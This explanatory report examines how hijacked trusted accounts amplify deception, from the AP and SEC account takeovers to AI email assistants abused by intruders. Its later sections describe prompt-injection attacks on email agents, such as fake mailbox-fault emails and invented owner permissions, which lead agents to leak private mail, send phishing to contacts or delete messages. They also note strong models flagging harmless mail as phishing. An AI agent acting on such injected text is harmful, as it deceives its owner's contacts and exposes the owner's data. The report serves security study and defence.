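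DW's *Bitcoin surges after US regulator X account hack* (2024) reported that Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the false post, to almost $48,000, an increase of only about 2%. In the model above, the increase could be this small even if nearly everybody believed the post, because investors already thought approval was likely. If they had put the probability at 90%, complete belief could raise it by only 10 points. The SEC did approve the funds a day later.

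The model does not explain why bitcoin fell by more than $2,000 after the SEC disowned the post, ending up lower than before the post. Some investors may have taken the confusion as a sign that approval was less certain than they had thought. Others may have sold because they saw how little the fake approval had raised the price.

Automatic sales probably contributed as well. Many people trade bitcoin with borrowed money, and exchanges automatically close their positions when the price moves too far against them. Unchained (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, cited data showing that exchanges closed more than $50 million of such positions in the hour after the news. Over 24 hours the total was more than $214 million, of which $131 million were bets that prices would rise and $83 million were bets that they would fall. Exchanges close some positions every day, so the post did not cause all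 of these closures, but a trader could lose money in the episode without having read the post.

Council admitted receiving about $50,000 for performing SIM swaps and was sentenced to 14 months in prison. The published case against him does not show how much his accomplices made by trading on the false news, if they traded at all.

### Forty-five accounts and $117,000

The effect of the third takeover was recorded in payments rather than prices. On July 15, 2020, hijackers used the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Kanye West, Apple, Uber and others to promise to double any bitcoin that people sent to a certain address. A post on Musk's account said the offer would last an hour, and others gave people 30 minutes. Some posts cited Covid-19 as the reason for the offer.

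Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) explains that the intruders got in by phoning employees and tricking them into giving up login details. Some of these employees could not manage users' accounts, but the intruders used their access to study the company's procedures and then went after colleagues who could. Using the internal support tools, they targeted 130 accounts and tweeted from 45. They could reset an account's password from the inside, so it made no difference how carefully its owner had protected it.

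Bitcoin transactions appear in a public ledger, so investigators could count the takings. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2020), the main address received about 415 transfers worth $117,457.58, an average of $283. The intruders moved nearly all of it out by the next day and returned nothing to the victims. The Justice Department's *Criminal Complaint* (2021), against another suspect, lists two more addresses that received about $6,700 in 100 transactions.

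This is a small return for hijacking accounts that belonged to some of the most famous names in the world, several with tens of millions of followers. If only a million people saw at least one of the posts, and each transfer came from a different person, about one reader in 2,400 sent money.

The most likely reason so few people paid is that they doubted a billionaire would double a stranger's money, whichever account the promise came from. The number of payments leaves out people who believed the offer but owned no bitcoin, since they could hardly have bought some and sent it within half an hour. It may also include several payments from one victim, and payments from people who suspected a scam but gambled a few dollars anyway.

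The owners' denials did not end this episode. Because the intruders could get into almost any account, Twitter temporarily blocked tweets and password changes on many accounts, including ones that had not been hijacked. It restored most of them late the same day.

The sum is also a poor measure of how much harm the intruders could have done. One of the hijacked accounts belonged to Biden, then a candidate for president. The intruders also opened the private messages of up to 36 accounts, including one belonging to an elected official in the Netherlands. A false statement about a war or a bank failure, posted from several of the hijacked accounts at once, might have moved markets far more than AP's tweet did.

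### Audience and trust

A hijacked public account gives an intruder two advantages, an audience and the audience's trust. The number of people who act on a post is roughly

$$\text{people who act} = \text{people who see it} \times \text{share of them who act}$$

Amplification concerns only the second factor, how many people see a post. If a new account with no followers had posted the same twelve words as AP's hijacked account at 1:07 pm, almost nobody would have seen them and stocks would not have moved. That result would not show how far readers trusted AP. A fair comparison would need an unknown account with just as many readers, but such accounts hardly exist because accounts usually gain readers by becoming known.

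The AP crash and the bitcoin spike both show that a false statement from a trusted account can move a large market within minutes, and that the effect on prices fades soon after a denial. Because of the sleeper effect, readers may still believe the statement after prices recover. Neither event can provide a figure for amplification.

The cases are also famous because something dramatic happened, and other takeovers are much less well known. The Syrian Electronic Army allegedly hijacked Reuters' Twitter account in August 2012 and posted false news about the Syrian war, and in May 2013 it did much the same with an E! Online account. It also hijacked accounts of the *New York Post* and *Time*. In August 2014 intruders used Yahoo's news account to report an Ebola outbreak in Atlanta. The average effect of all these takeovers on markets would be far smaller than that of the AP hijacking.

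People may believe a false post even when stock prices don't move. On July 4, 2011, intruders hijacked the Fox News politics account and announced that Obama had been killed, a graver claim than the one on AP's account. The stock exchanges were closed for Independence Day, so prices could not reflect any reaction.

### Ghostwriter

The effects of political deception can seldom be measured in money. In 2020 the security company FireEye, whose researchers later worked under the name Mandiant, described a campaign it called Ghostwriter. Since at least 2017, the campaign had aimed false stories at readers in Lithuania, Latvia and Poland, mostly to turn them against NATO and the American troops stationed there.

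The operators broke into the websites of news outlets and institutions and published invented articles or forged letters there. They then spread the links through emails that imitated real senders and articles by invented authors. In April 2020, for example, the website of Poland's War Studies University carried a forged letter in which its commander appeared to urge Polish soldiers to resist an American "occupation". The operators later also hijacked Polish politicians' social media accounts and posted false or embarrassing material in their names. Mandiant linked the hackers to Belarus, while the European Union blamed Russia.

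Investigators could list the forgeries and show how the operators spread them, but this does not reveal how many people read them or changed their minds. Nor could investigators count payments, because a soldier who believed the forged letter did not send anyone money. The campaign shows that its operators thought a real institution's website was worth breaking into when they could have published the same letter on their own. They may have wanted the institution's credibility, or only a link that journalists would take seriously enough to open.

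### What AI-made content adds

The AP, SEC and Twitter hijackers did not need AI. Their messages were a few typed sentences, and better prose would hardly have helped. With AI, someone who hijacks a public account can also post evidence that used to be expensive to fake, such as a video of the owner speaking or a photograph of the claimed event.

In June 2024, hijackers took over the YouTube channel of Australia's Seven News and streamed an AI-generated Elon Musk, who invited viewers to send cryptocurrency and get back twice as much. Hijackers had made the same offer on Twitter in 2020 using only typed text, and collected more than $117,000. Measuring what the AI video added would therefore require knowing how many of the channel's viewers paid because of it. No published figure shows this, and the public record of 2025 and 2026 does not seem to contain one for any hijacked official, media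 or celebrity account that carried AI-made material.

In an incident without a hijacking, on May 22, 2023, Twitter accounts, including one that imitated the news agency Bloomberg, spread a picture of an explosion near the Pentagon that was probably AI-generated. The S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% and recovered once local officials denied the report. As a rough comparison, that is about a third of the fall in 2013, when intruders posted from AP's real account without a picture. The incidents differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the real account. The 2013 report of an injured president was worse news than an explosion near the Pentagon, and by 2023 investors had already seen AP's false alarm.

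## Stolen mailboxes that come with an AI assistant

A thief who takes over a work mailbox usually has to read through it to find anything useful. The mailbox may hold years of correspondence but only a few lines that matter, such as a mention of an unpaid invoice or of a document that a colleague is waiting for. Many email programs now include an AI assistant that can search the owner's messages and files, summarise them and draft replies. An intruder who is signed in to the account can use the assistant too.

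### The demonstration of 2024

Michael Bargury, a former Microsoft security architect, demonstrated the idea in August 2024 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. He co-founded Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The demonstration used Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers questions from an organisation's emails, messages and files. Zenity's team had written a program called LOLCopilot to exploit Copilot. According to *Living off Microsoft Copilot* by Bargury, Sharbat and colleagues (2024), the program worked with the default settings at any organisation that had Copilot switched on.

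Zenity Labs' *Phishing is Dead, Long Live Spear Phishing* describes an example in which an intruder controls the account of an employee called Kris. Copilot named the colleagues Kris worked with most and summarised their latest exchanges. One of them, Jane, was waiting for Kris to send a file of company guidelines. Copilot listed who else was copied into that conversation and drafted the email Jane expected, so the intruder only had to attach a malicious file with a suitable name. A script could repeat the process for each of Kris's other close colleagues and send the emails.

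Kris's account already gave the intruder all of this information. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024) lists the demonstration as "post-compromise", meaning that it begins after a break-in. Copilot did the reading and writing for the intruder. Ho and colleagues had suggested that this labour was one reason so few intruders tailored their messages in 2018. Copilot also found a message that the recipient had asked for. In the university trial described above, some victims had happened to discuss professional development with their supervisor on the day the fake email arrived. With an assistant that can search past conversations, a thief can deliberately match a fake email to one of them.

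The program could also imitate the account owner's writing style and send mass mailings in the owner's name, according to Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024). Some of Bargury's other demonstrations steered Copilot from outside by prompt injection and needed no hijacked account. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft’s AI Copilot can be weaponized as an ‘automated phishing machine’*, pointed out that all the demonstrations were proofs of concept, not evidence that criminals were widely using Copilot this way. Microsoft said it was working with Bargury on the weaknesses. But Microsoft designed Copilot to draft emails in its user's style, and it can't take that ability away from an intruder without also taking it away from the owner, unless it can tell the two apart.

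### Barracuda's staged attack

In August 2026 Barracuda, the email security company whose customers' mail Ho and colleagues had studied, simulated an attack that ran from a phishing email to a payment. *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* describes the work of the company's red team, employees who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission. The team also used Copilot, though Barracuda expects other assistants to work equally well.

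The attackers in the test began with access to an ordinary employee's account. SecurityWeek's news article *Weaponized Email AI Assistants Could Help Attackers Hijack Accounts* calls getting that access the most difficult part of the attack, and the assistant did not help with it. Once inside, the attackers had Copilot create a mailbox rule to hide alerts about unusual sign-ins. Any account owner can make such a rule by hand, and the intruder at the energy companies made a broader one. Copilot saved the attackers a few minutes and a search for the right menu.

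The attackers then asked the assistant about the organisation's structure and the employee's current conversations. They could already search the mail, but keyword search works best for someone who knows which words to look for, and an outsider who has never heard of the company's projects or managers doesn't. The assistant can answer a general question about what is going on, so it probably saved them more time at this stage than at any earlier one.

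The employee had an open email thread with the chief executive about a budget approval. Copilot drafted a reply in the employee's style, with space for a link to a supposed invoice. The stolen account provided a genuine address and an existing thread, and its messages counted as internal mail. SecurityWeek notes that the attackers took this route because a phishing email sent to the chief executive from outside would probably have set off alarms.

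In the simulation, the chief executive followed the link, and the attackers used a fake sign-in page to steal the session token for the chief executive's account. Tycoon2FA's customers used the same method. The AI assistant had no part in this step.

The attackers hid the sign-in alerts again and asked the AI assistant in the chief executive's mailbox for a summary of recent financial emails. Within seconds it listed a contract payment of $247,500 that was awaiting final approval. A patient thief could have found this by reading the emails, much as the group that stole more than $38 million watched its victims' correspondence. Barracuda adds that asking for a summary avoided the odd search patterns and bulk downloads that might have exposed an intruder.

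The attackers used Copilot to draft an email in the chief executive's usual tone that named the payment and asked the finance team to send it to a different bank account. The team changed the bank details and paid. A forwarding rule sent the team's replies to the attackers and hid them from the chief executive, so the attackers could answer any questions themselves. Finally, they used Copilot to find the messages connected with the fraud and deleted them.

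The assistant gave the attackers no access beyond what the stolen accounts already had. Barracuda acknowledges this and calls the attack "not fundamentally new". IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test* quotes Daniel Avulov, a researcher on Barracuda's red team, as saying that assistants can become "unwitting malicious insiders" and improve both the quality and the speed of an attack. The gain in speed is clear, at least for the search. The claim about quality rests on the imitated style, which Barracuda did not test on anyone outside the exercise.

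### A simulation in which everything worked

The test shows that a widely used assistant will carry out each of these tasks for an intruder. Language models often refuse to help with fraud, but none of these requests looked like fraud. An executive might well ask for a summary of pending payments or a draft email about a supplier's new bank account, and the assistant had no sign that someone else was asking.

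Barracuda's demonstration does not show how often criminals do this or how often it would work. SecurityWeek remarked that "all the chips fell nicely" for the researchers and that they did not mean to indicate what was likely. Barracuda ran the attack in its own laboratory and does not describe any independent person who had to decide whether to follow the link or change the bank details, so the chief executive's click and the finance team's payment are best read as part of the scenario. Barracuda also sells products that it says would have caught the attack, which gives it a reason to present the danger vividly, though not to invent a capability that any Copilot customer could check.

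Field experiments give some idea of the missing probabilities. In the university trial, 10.9% of employees entered data when an email seemed to come from their supervisor. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024), in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, cite research in which AI-automated phishing fooled 60% of participants. Suppose that the chance of deceiving the chief executive lies somewhere between those figures and that the finance team would then pay half the time, which is a guess. The chance that both deceptions succeed is

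$$0.109 \times 0.5 \approx 5\% \quad \text{to} \quad 0.6 \times 0.5 = 30\%$$

This leaves out the chance that the mailbox contains no large payment worth redirecting. The attackers can also try again with another executive, and with the assistant the next draft takes almost no effort, but each failed attempt gives somebody a chance to report it.

Neither Zenity nor Barracuda timed the same attack done by hand. To see what a saving in time might be worth, suppose that one hijacked mailbox in a thousand leads to a fraud of $123,000, the average loss in BEC complaints to the FBI in 2025. A mailbox is then worth $123 to a thief before costs. The other figures here are also invented:

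| | Four hours of reading, at $40 an hour | 15 minutes with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per mailbox | $160 | $10 |
| Profit if 1 mailbox in 1,000 leads to a fraud | −$37 | $113 |
| Profit if 1 mailbox in 100 leads to a fraud | $1,070 | $1,220 |

The assistant raises the profit from a promising mailbox, such as a finance director's, by about 14%, though a thief would have read that mailbox anyway. It matters much more for mailboxes that were not worth reading before, such as those of junior staff and very small firms. If this is right, assistants would mainly increase the number of hijacked accounts that thieves exploit properly, and would do less to improve attacks on their best targets.

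### The assistant's own records

An intruder who uses the owner's assistant may leave a record of every question, and SecurityWeek says that the chatbot's logs would normally reveal such use. Hiding sign-in alerts from the account's owner, as the rule created by Barracuda's team did, does not delete those logs. In 2024, however, Bargury said that attackers could use Copilot to extract data without producing logs, according to Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*. The two statements may concern different logs, or Microsoft may have changed its product in between. Logs help only if somebody looks at them, and most of the questions in Barracuda's test would look like normal work.

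Microsoft (2025) described a phishing campaign that used a compromised account and code that AI had apparently helped to disguise. Microsoft's filters blocked it, and the company argued that attackers' use of AI often introduces new oddities that defenders can look for. Mail drafted by the victim's own assistant would probably lack such oddities, because the same assistant may also have drafted the victim's genuine mail.

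### The Binance theft

Attackers used a victim's AI tool in at least one large real theft. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Binance published its first findings on November 3. The most detailed account of them is by Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, and it starts in the summer:

1. **June.** An engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers knew the engineer's role and the names of colleagues.
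2. **September.** Somebody posing as a project director contacted a second engineer through a legitimate job-hunting platform. A supposed recruiter shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to build trust. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test onto a work computer, and hidden code in it gave the attackers access.
3. **October 20.** Working from the second engineer's computer, the attackers used an internal AI tool to get into the machines of two more employees. One was the engineer from June. The other was a third engineer, who wrote wallet software.
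4. **October 29.** The attackers signed in to the third engineer's computer with the first engineer's stolen credentials at hand, and ran a malicious script against the service that authorises withdrawals. Between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, five wallets sent them 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and other currencies followed.

Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, reported no evidence that the wallets' private keys had leaked. The thieves had submitted withdrawals through a service that the wallets already accepted instructions from. Like a thief in a managing director's mailbox, they needed control of a trusted channel, but here they had to get instructions past a computer system rather than convince a clerk. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85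 billion, 45% of the total, by November 3. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it.

According to the dated steps in Constantin's article, the AI tool helped the attackers reach two more computers. Nine days later, they stole the money with credentials they found there. By then they had spent more than four months preparing, mostly by deceiving people with invented identities. The tool has a larger role in the article's opening summary, where the attackers use it to take control of the wallets.

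Ori Segal, the chief executive of Cybore, similarly argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing about the hack was that the victim had AI and the attackers used it. The tampered programming tool, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and the over-broad permission were all familiar, and Segal said, "None of it required a model". Segal thinks most experts have asked what attackers can do with AI models, and few have asked what attackers can do with the AI tools of the companies they break into.

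The published steps only partly support Segal's argument, because they show that the attackers could have carried out the other steps without AI, but not that they did. A language model could have written the recruiter's messages, and Constantin notes warnings from security experts that such groups may be using AI in cryptocurrency thefts. It is also unclear whether the attackers needed Binance's tool, since they already controlled a computer inside the company and might have found another way to reach the two engineers. Segal's company makes software that looks for suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so it has a commercial interest in concern about fake interviews, but this argument directs attention away from them.

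The published accounts of the Binance case don't specify whether the tool sent the two engineers something that they trusted and opened, or gave the attackers a technical route to the engineers' machines. The case is a multi-billion-dollar example of a trusted internal source deceiving colleagues only if the engineers trusted what the tool sent. Otherwise, the main fault was the tool's permissions, and the deception ended with the job interview. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which fits either explanation.

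More detail may come out. Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* reported that Binance called its findings preliminary and was withholding some technical details to keep other attackers from using them. *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach* (Bulusu, 2026) reported that by November 24 the exchange had hired three security firms, including Mandiant, to review its procedures.

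### When the style is right too

After an account takeover, recipients can't detect the thief from the sender's address, but odd wording may still reveal the fraud. In the university trial, victims who answered the questionnaire commonly said they had checked the address or the wording. A thief who used the mailbox's AI assistant to write in the owner's style would pass both checks.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, 200 of the 9,110 requests from the managing director's real account were fraudulent. Suppose now that the clerk phones the managing director only when a request sounds wrong. One genuine request in ten does, and so do nine frauds in ten if thieves use their own style, or one in ten if they imitate the managing director's:

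| | Thieves use their own style | Thieves imitate the managing director |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that sound wrong, so the clerk phones | 1,071 | 911 |
| Frauds that the clerk catches | 180 | 20 |
| Frauds that the clerk pays | 20 | 180 |
| Chance that a request that sounds wrong is fraudulent | 17% | 2.2% |

The clerk makes almost as many calls as before but catches a ninth as many frauds. A request with an odd tone is now no more likely to be fraudulent than any other request from the account, so a clerk who keeps phoning because of tone may come to think that phoning is a waste of time.

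The drop from 90% to 10% is an assumption, and the demonstrations do not show how large the real drop would be. Neither Zenity nor Barracuda reported whether colleagues could tell the assistant's drafts from the owner's real emails. To find out, researchers could send the same request from the same account in three versions, one in the assistant's imitation of the owner, one in fluent but neutral prose and one in the owner's own words, and compare how many people comply with each. The university trial came closest to this, but GPT-4 had no samples of the supposed sender's writing.

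Imitating the account owner's writing style is of limited use in payment fraud. A request to use a new bank account may be only two sentences long, too short to show much style, and a thief can copy a greeting and a signature from the sent folder without AI. Imitation probably matters more in a longer exchange. If a doubtful clerk writes back, the thief has to produce several natural replies quickly, sometimes in a language the thief writes badly. The intruder at the energy companies had to do this for everyone who asked, and an assistant could draft such replies.

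The risk also depends on how the owner uses the assistant. If a managing director lets it draft most emails, colleagues gradually get used to its version of the director's voice. A thief who takes over the account has the same assistant and the same past emails to work from, and colleagues have little of the director's own writing to compare the thief's emails with.

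## AI agents steered into deceiving their owner's contacts

Barracuda's staged attack started from an account the attackers already controlled. But an attacker may not need to break into an account if its owner lets an AI agent read and send mail, because an email to the owner can steer the agent into writing to the owner's contacts in the owner's name.

### From an incoming email to a genuine outgoing one

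The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker writes to the owner's address, which may appear on a website or a business card.
2. The owner asks the agent for something routine, such as a summary of the morning's mail. The agent fetches the new messages, and the attacker's text ends up beside the owner's request in the material that the language model works from.
3. From this mixed text the model infers what the owner wants, what condition the mailbox is in and what the agent may do. The attacker's email is meant to make one of these inferences false.
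4. The model chooses an action and outputs a tool call, a short structured command such as one to send a certain text to a certain address. The software around the model carries it out with the access that the owner granted.
5. The owner's email provider sends the message.

The attacker has succeeded once the model misreads the situation, but email authentication checks only the message the agent then sends, and every header in that message is accurate. The owner could still find the message in the sent folder, unless the agent has permission to delete mail and the attacker has had it delete the message.

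### A false picture of the mailbox

The simplest prompt injection is an order in an email for the agent to ignore its task and do something else. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* compared four standard versions of this attack, which worked in only 4.58% to 8.13% of trials. These orders conflict with the developer's instructions and the owner's request, and safety training makes models likely to refuse an open demand to leak private mail or send phishing emails.

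Instead of giving such an order, the researchers' own method uses an email with false signs of a technical fault in the mailbox. The email also gives a plausible procedure for dealing with the fault, which includes the harmful action. The agent keeps pursuing the owner's task and treats the fault as something to clear first. A caller could trick a receptionist the same way by pretending that the switchboard is failing and that calls must go to another number until somebody repairs it.

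To test the method, the researchers built email agents with four common software frameworks and six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They tried five emails on each combination for each of four goals, which made 480 trials:

| Attacker's goal | Successes in 120 trials |
|---|---|
| Agent sends the owner's private mail to the attacker | 92 (77%) |
| Agent sends a phishing link to one of the owner's contacts | 81 (68%) |
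| Agent gives the owner false content | 95 (79%) |
| Agent fills the mailbox with drafts or deletes mail | 85 (71%) |

In total, 353 attacks succeeded, or 73.54%. The best competing method, which automatically rewrites an attack until it works on a test model, succeeded 33.13% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant model, with 57.5% of attacks succeeding, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least resistant, with 85%.

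The false fault mattered most to the attack's success. The success rate fell to 23% when the researchers left out only the fault, and to 40% when they left out only the procedure. Two people also read the models' available reasoning in all 353 successful trials and found that the model had treated the fault as real and as an obstacle to the owner's task every time. This fits the researchers' explanation, though a model's written reasoning does not always show what determined its action.

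Of the 127 failures, only 16 were explicit refusals. In another 12, the agent asked for confirmation or further authority. It doubted or ignored the fault in 27, accepted the fault but not the proposed remedy in 21, and tried to do the job but made mistakes in 25. The remaining 26 had other causes, such as a missing tool. A more capable model might have completed the attack in some of the cases where the agent tried and failed.

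The researchers then hijacked each of 63 existing email applications at least once, though this result depends on repeated attempts. Using Gmail and each of the six models in turn, they needed 696 emails to hijack 378 combinations of application and model, an average of 1.84 each. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 54%, and only about 2% of applications would survive five attempts. An attacker can easily send five emails, so "all 63" fairly describes the risk, even though not every email worked.

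In the 63 applications, the researchers tested only whether the agent would leak private mail, using invented mail and their own accounts. The figures for sending phishing to contacts come from agents the researchers built themselves. They found that 57 of the 63 applications could act without asking the user to approve each step, which suggests that many could also send phishing, though this is an inference. They reported the weaknesses to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged them. The weaknesses had not been fixed when the researchers published.

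### A hijacked agent and a deceived reader

In the phishing trials, an attack succeeded if an email with the phishing link arrived in an account that the researchers had set up to play the contact. Nobody read the email as a real message from a colleague or had to decide whether to follow the link. The 68% therefore measures how often an attacker could get a genuine-looking email sent, not how often someone would believe it.

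The university trial by Bethany and colleagues gives a rough idea of that second chance, since 10.9% of employees entered data when an email seemed to come from their supervisor and 1.1% when it seemed to come from an unknown colleague. Suppose that the hijacked agent writes to 20 contacts, an invented number, and that they respond as the supervisor's staff did:

$$0.675 \times 20 \times 0.109 \approx 1.5 \text{ victims}$$

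If the attacker wrote to the same 20 people while posing as a colleague they didn't know, the expected number would be about 0.2 (20 × 0.011). The attacker would also need to know who those people were, whereas the agent can look up the owner's frequent correspondents. But the supervisor's advantage in that trial came partly from a more suitable request, and an agent may write a worse email than a professional would. Many of the owner's contacts may also be less influenced by the owner's name than staff are by a supervisor's.

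No published experiment appears to have tested the whole attack, from the attacker's email through a hijacked agent to a recipient who was unaware of the experiment. Such a trial would raise the same ethical problems as the Indiana experiment and a new one, because the agent's owner would unknowingly deceive colleagues.

### Persuading an agent without technical tricks

Criminals can also write to an agent as they would to a person. Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested this at Carnegie Mellon University in *AgentPhishing*. Their emails contained no forged system messages or orders to ignore instructions, so they had to rely on ordinary social engineering. A typical email thanked the reader for an update on a shared project, mentioned a call the previous Thursday, and asked for a password-like token needed to finish the job.

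The emails came from a process of trial and error. One model edited a set of writing instructions, and a second model wrote emails from them. A judge model rejected instructions that led to unrealistic emails. The agent under attack then handled the remaining emails. If the agent did worse than before, the new instructions replaced the old ones, and the process began again.

The agent saw each email's sender, subject, text and links. It had to choose an action and could also draft a reply, but it sent nothing. Tan and colleagues counted a phishing email as detected if the agent chose to report, archive or ignore it, or to unsubscribe. They counted the agent as complying if it chose to click the link or provide information, or if it drafted an unsafe reply.

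Six agents first handled phishing emails from public collections, many of them from the 2000s. They detected all of these emails and complied with none, though the emails may well have been in the models' training data. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still detected every email when the attacks were optimised for each agent. GPT-5.4 missed about half of its optimised emails but complied with only one in 11. Qwen3.7-Plus detected none of its 12 and complied with 10.

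Tan and colleagues then tried seven sets of emails on nine further models that had played no part in the optimisation. Added together, the sets contained 82 phishing emails and 58 harmless ones:

| Agent's model | Phishing emails detected (of 82) | Phishing emails complied with (of 82) | Harmless emails reported as phishing (of 58) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 82 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 | 0 | 10 |
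| Grok 4.6 | 81 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 32 | 25 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 7 | 40 | 0 |
| Qwen Turbo | 6 | 39 | 0 |
| Qwen Max | 5 | 65 | 0 |

The strongest of the nine models never complied, but they raised false alarms. GPT-5.6 reported about a third of the harmless emails as phishing, and Grok 4.6 reported about two fifths. Few owners would keep an agent that did this to their real mail, and tuning it to raise fewer alarms might make it miss more attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, did fairly well at both resisting attacks and avoiding false alarms. The weakest four are cheap or older models, but weaker models may be common in practice because price matters to anyone who runs an agent over thousands of emails a day.

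Even stronger models came out later in 2026 and may do better. But a model that resists these emails may still be vulnerable to the method in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, which relies on a kind of forged technical message that Tan and colleagues excluded. They also tested each model in each set on only 11 or 12 phishing emails.

Tan and colleagues had a model score 180 evaluated emails for six persuasion techniques and correlated the scores with the outcomes (on a scale from −1 to 1). Agents tended to miss emails that presented the request as part of work already under way (0.24), which is particularly relevant to hijacked accounts. They tended to catch emails that relied on authority (−0.15) or urgency (−0.20).

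These associations are weak, but a small experiment found a similar pattern. With the original instructions, GPT-5.4 detected 25% of phishing emails. When Tan and colleagues removed the appeal to continuing work, it detected 58%, and when they replaced that appeal with authority and urgency, it detected all of them. Gemini 3.5 Flash detected 67%, 92% and 100% under the same three conditions.

Companies often train staff to be suspicious of urgent orders from a boss, and AI agents seem to be similarly wary. The emails that got past them were friendly and dull, and referred to a ticket or a call that had never existed. An attacker who has hijacked a colleague's account could refer to a real ticket. The agent could then search its owner's mail, find the earlier messages and take them as confirmation. Tan and colleagues tested only single emails without any history, so we don't know how much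 more convincing a genuine thread would make them.

### Why agents may always fall

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue against the common view that prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in data. In their example, an email asks a company's AI assistant for a travel refund and mentions that the head of department has approved it. The assistant should rely on the approval if it is real, but a defence based on the common view would stop it from acting on anything it finds in an email.

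Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their alternative on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether sharing information is proper depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and the terms on which it is shared. A patient may properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, for example, but the doctor may not properly share it with the patient's employer. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five questions to an agent's actions. An attacker succeeds by supplying a false answer to one of them, such as who made the request or what the owner agreed to.

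The test used an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose owner had asked only for something like a summary and had not authorised it to send anything. Another copy of the same model played the attacker. It knew the assistant's standing instructions and could revise its emails after each failure, with up to 45 attempts in each of 150 scenarios. The assistant sent an unauthorised email in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrefined emails. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

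Most of the successful emails included a statement that the attacker had invented and attributed to the owner. Given an unrefined email, the assistant noted that the sender was only claiming to have permission and flagged the email as an attack. Given the refined version, it treated the invented statement as the owner's own words. The best emails also worked on models that the attacker had not written them for. In these cases, Gemini 3 Pro sent the unauthorised email 92.6% of the time, GPT-5.2 89.3% and GPT-5.4 63.3%.

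The 96.7% figure shows that the model did not reliably distinguish what its owner had said from what an email claimed the owner had said. It does not show that a stranger could get a fraudulent payment request out of almost any assistant. The test counted any use of the sending tool, and typical requests were mild, such as acknowledging that a document had arrived. The attacker also had the assistant's instructions and many attempts.

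The "always" in the title rests on an argument about information, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also set out as a proof. Suppose an email says that the owner approved a refund over the phone. In one world the owner did, and in another the sender made it up. If the agent cannot check, it has exactly the same information in both worlds, so it must act with the same probability *p* in both. Then

$$P(\text{carries out the fraud}) + P(\text{refuses the genuine request}) = p + (1 - p) = 1$$

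When fraudulent requests look the same as genuine ones, an agent that falls for only 10% of the frauds must also refuse 90% of the genuine requests. Better training cannot remove this trade-off, because the text does not show which requests are genuine.

The proof applies only where the agent cannot tell the two worlds apart. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it does not establish that such pairs of worlds always exist, since that depends on what the agent can check. They argue that such pairs do always exist because an attacker can invent an unlimited range of circumstances, while each means of checking covers only some of them.

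The argument also applies to people, such as the clerk who gets an email about a new bank account. The clerk can phone the managing director to check, just as the agent can ask its owner. Checking takes time, and an agent that asks about everything saves its owner very little work. A check is easily worth the time for a €50,000 invoice, but probably not for confirming a lunch.

*Your Mailbox Is Mine* found that warning an agent in its instructions not to obey text in emails barely helped, and the attack still succeeded in more than 71% of trials. The researchers then added a program that checked with the email provider whether the claimed fault existed, and also checked whether the proposed action was within the owner's request. None of the 480 attacks succeeded, though they used the method the program was designed to stop. The program could verify the fault because the provider records the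 mailbox's actual condition. No such record exists for a claim about what a department head said in person.

Some software instead tries to recognise attacks by their wording. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian made 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause. In one version, the clause claimed that the assistant already had permission, and in the other it was a neutral remark. Two widely available detectors could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

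### Requests from colleagues and from other agents

An agent can also receive messages from a hijacked account. Nahar and colleagues tested only how language models rate arguments, not whether they carry out requests. Measuring how much a trusted account amplifies deception of agents would require sending the same request to the same agent from a colleague's address and from a stranger's. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian did this, but the latter came close in several ways.

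When the owner had not authorised any sending, an assistant running on Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, replied to 54.0% of the emails that falsely claimed permission and 49.8% of the paired neutral ones. A version of the model with extra training to resist prompt injection did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1%. The false claim added only three or four percentage points because both models already replied far too readily without it.

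A second experiment dealt with trust built up over time. In 300 simulated conversations, the owner delegated a certain kind of request to the agent. In some of them, the agent then handled between one and ten proper requests from the sender to whom the delegation applied. Finally it received one request that went beyond what the owner had delegated, and the researchers recorded how often it complied:

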